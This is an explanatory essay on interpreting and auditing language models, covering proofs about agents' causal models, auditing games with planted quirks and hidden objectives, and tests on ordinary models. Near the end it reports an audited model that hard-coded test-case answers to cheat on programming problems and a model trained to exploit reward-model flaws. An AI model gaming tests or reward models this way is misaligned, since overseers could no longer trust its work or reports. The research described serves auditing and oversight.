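We can sometimes infer something about a system's inner structure just from how well it performs. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes in many ways must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In 2025, they and two colleagues proved a related result about agents that can achieve goals requiring many steps.

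The idea behind the 2025 proof is to let the agent choose between goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. We tell it to push ten times and let it choose which of these to aim for:

- the door opens at most *k* times
- the door opens more than *k* times

The door has a 65% chance of opening more than 6 times, so a competent robot chooses that when *k* is 6. The door has a 62% chance of opening at most 7 times, so the robot switches when *k* is 7. From this switch we can infer, without looking inside the robot, that each push succeeds between about 65% and 74% of the time. Using more pushes would narrow the range.

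The interpreter doesn't need a training record for this, but does need to know what the inputs and outputs mean, including what counts as the door being open, which actions the robot can take and which goal it has been set. The 2025 result also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, that the environment's rules don't change, and that the agent is competent at a wide range of goals. We can learn nothing useful from it about an agent whose goals never extend beyond the next step.

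The conclusion is also limited, because the proof shows only that the robot's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probability. It doesn't identify which activation, if any, carries it, and it would hold equally well for a huge table of good choices. To use such a result in interpretability, we would still have to find an activation that carries the probability. The result does at least give us a reason to look for one, whereas Jonas and Kording didn't know to search for an adder.

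### From planted behaviours to ordinary networks

Success in an auditing game shows that a method can find something researchers put into a network. The method may also find what a network learned in ordinary training, depending on how similar the two cases are.

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in small language models, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Some versions were still much easier to read than others. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Changing only how the training data was generated also changed the results,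 and the ranking of the training methods varied from one quirk to another.

The methods generally did better when they could compare a model with a copy from before the quirk was added. Such a copy is part of the training record, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many advanced models have no natural equivalent. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) also relies on reference models. The researchers planted three objectives, including promotion of a fictional dessert brand, and the right feature ranked first in all six runs. But the ranking compared texts that displayed the objective with texts that didn't, so the researchers had to know which objective to look for.

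Planted behaviours are often thought to be unrealistically easy to find, because brief training on one topic leaves obvious traces. If so, a method that fails to find them should be even less likely to work on ordinary models. Zhong and colleagues make this argument about their own negative results.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the training in Pando had damaged the models, lowering their scores for general conversation to about 86% of the original model's. When they retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method, the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a model into word scores, tended to improve most on the models that recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some methods may have failed on Pando partly because the models were damaged. Planted cases can therefore be too easy or too hard, and a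 method's success or failure on them doesn't necessarily carry over to other models.

The most direct evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary models, mostly in response to real users' prompts, and test possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma-3-27B said that a function call in a user's script would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

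Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in words. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved its predictions here. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The written descriptions explicitly identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

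This result means that success in an auditing game is poor evidence that the same tool will explain an ordinary model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the tools fail on everything that ordinary training produces. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden objective, and the researchers didn't allow interventions on the activations because these could have nearly revealed the answer. A capable model may also have been able to learn most of what there was to know from the conversation alone.

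Othello-GPT falls between the two. Nobody planted a board in it, but anyone who knows the rules can calculate the board and check a reading against it. Such cases give better support for reading ordinary networks, though mainly those whose inputs come from something equally easy to calculate.

### What a theory of the training adds

Interpretation would still be necessary with the training record because, as Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The record is more useful as a source of hypotheses. One of the AuditBench models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed relevant features, including one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. If an investigator knows that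 training rewarded a model for writing programs that pass tests, cheating on tests is one of the first things to check.

The training data also show which properties usually occurred together. Suppose that in nearly all the sentences a model learned from, the noun nearest the verb had the same number as the subject. An activation that tracked the nearest noun would then have served almost as well as one that tracked the subject, so the interpreter should test sentences that begin "The man with the children", where the two nouns differ in number. The interpreter can't predict the result from the training data. Lovering and Pavlick's classifiers, for example, often relied on shape even though colour had predicted the class equally well in training.

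A theory of the training can also predict behaviour on new inputs. Marks and colleagues rewarded their model for exploiting only some of the flaws described in the documents, and when they tested it on others, it exploited those too. The hypothesis that the model was trying to please reward models predicted this, but a list of the habits rewarded in training wouldn't have.

Interpreters without the training record can still run tests like these, because general knowledge often suggests which properties to separate. For example, any English speaker can think of a sentence in which the subject and the nearest noun differ. The record matters most when the training data contained a pattern nobody would guess, such as praise reserved for one company's staff. The agent that discovered that pattern had no reason to test for it until the model began generating fictional users who worked at Anthropic.
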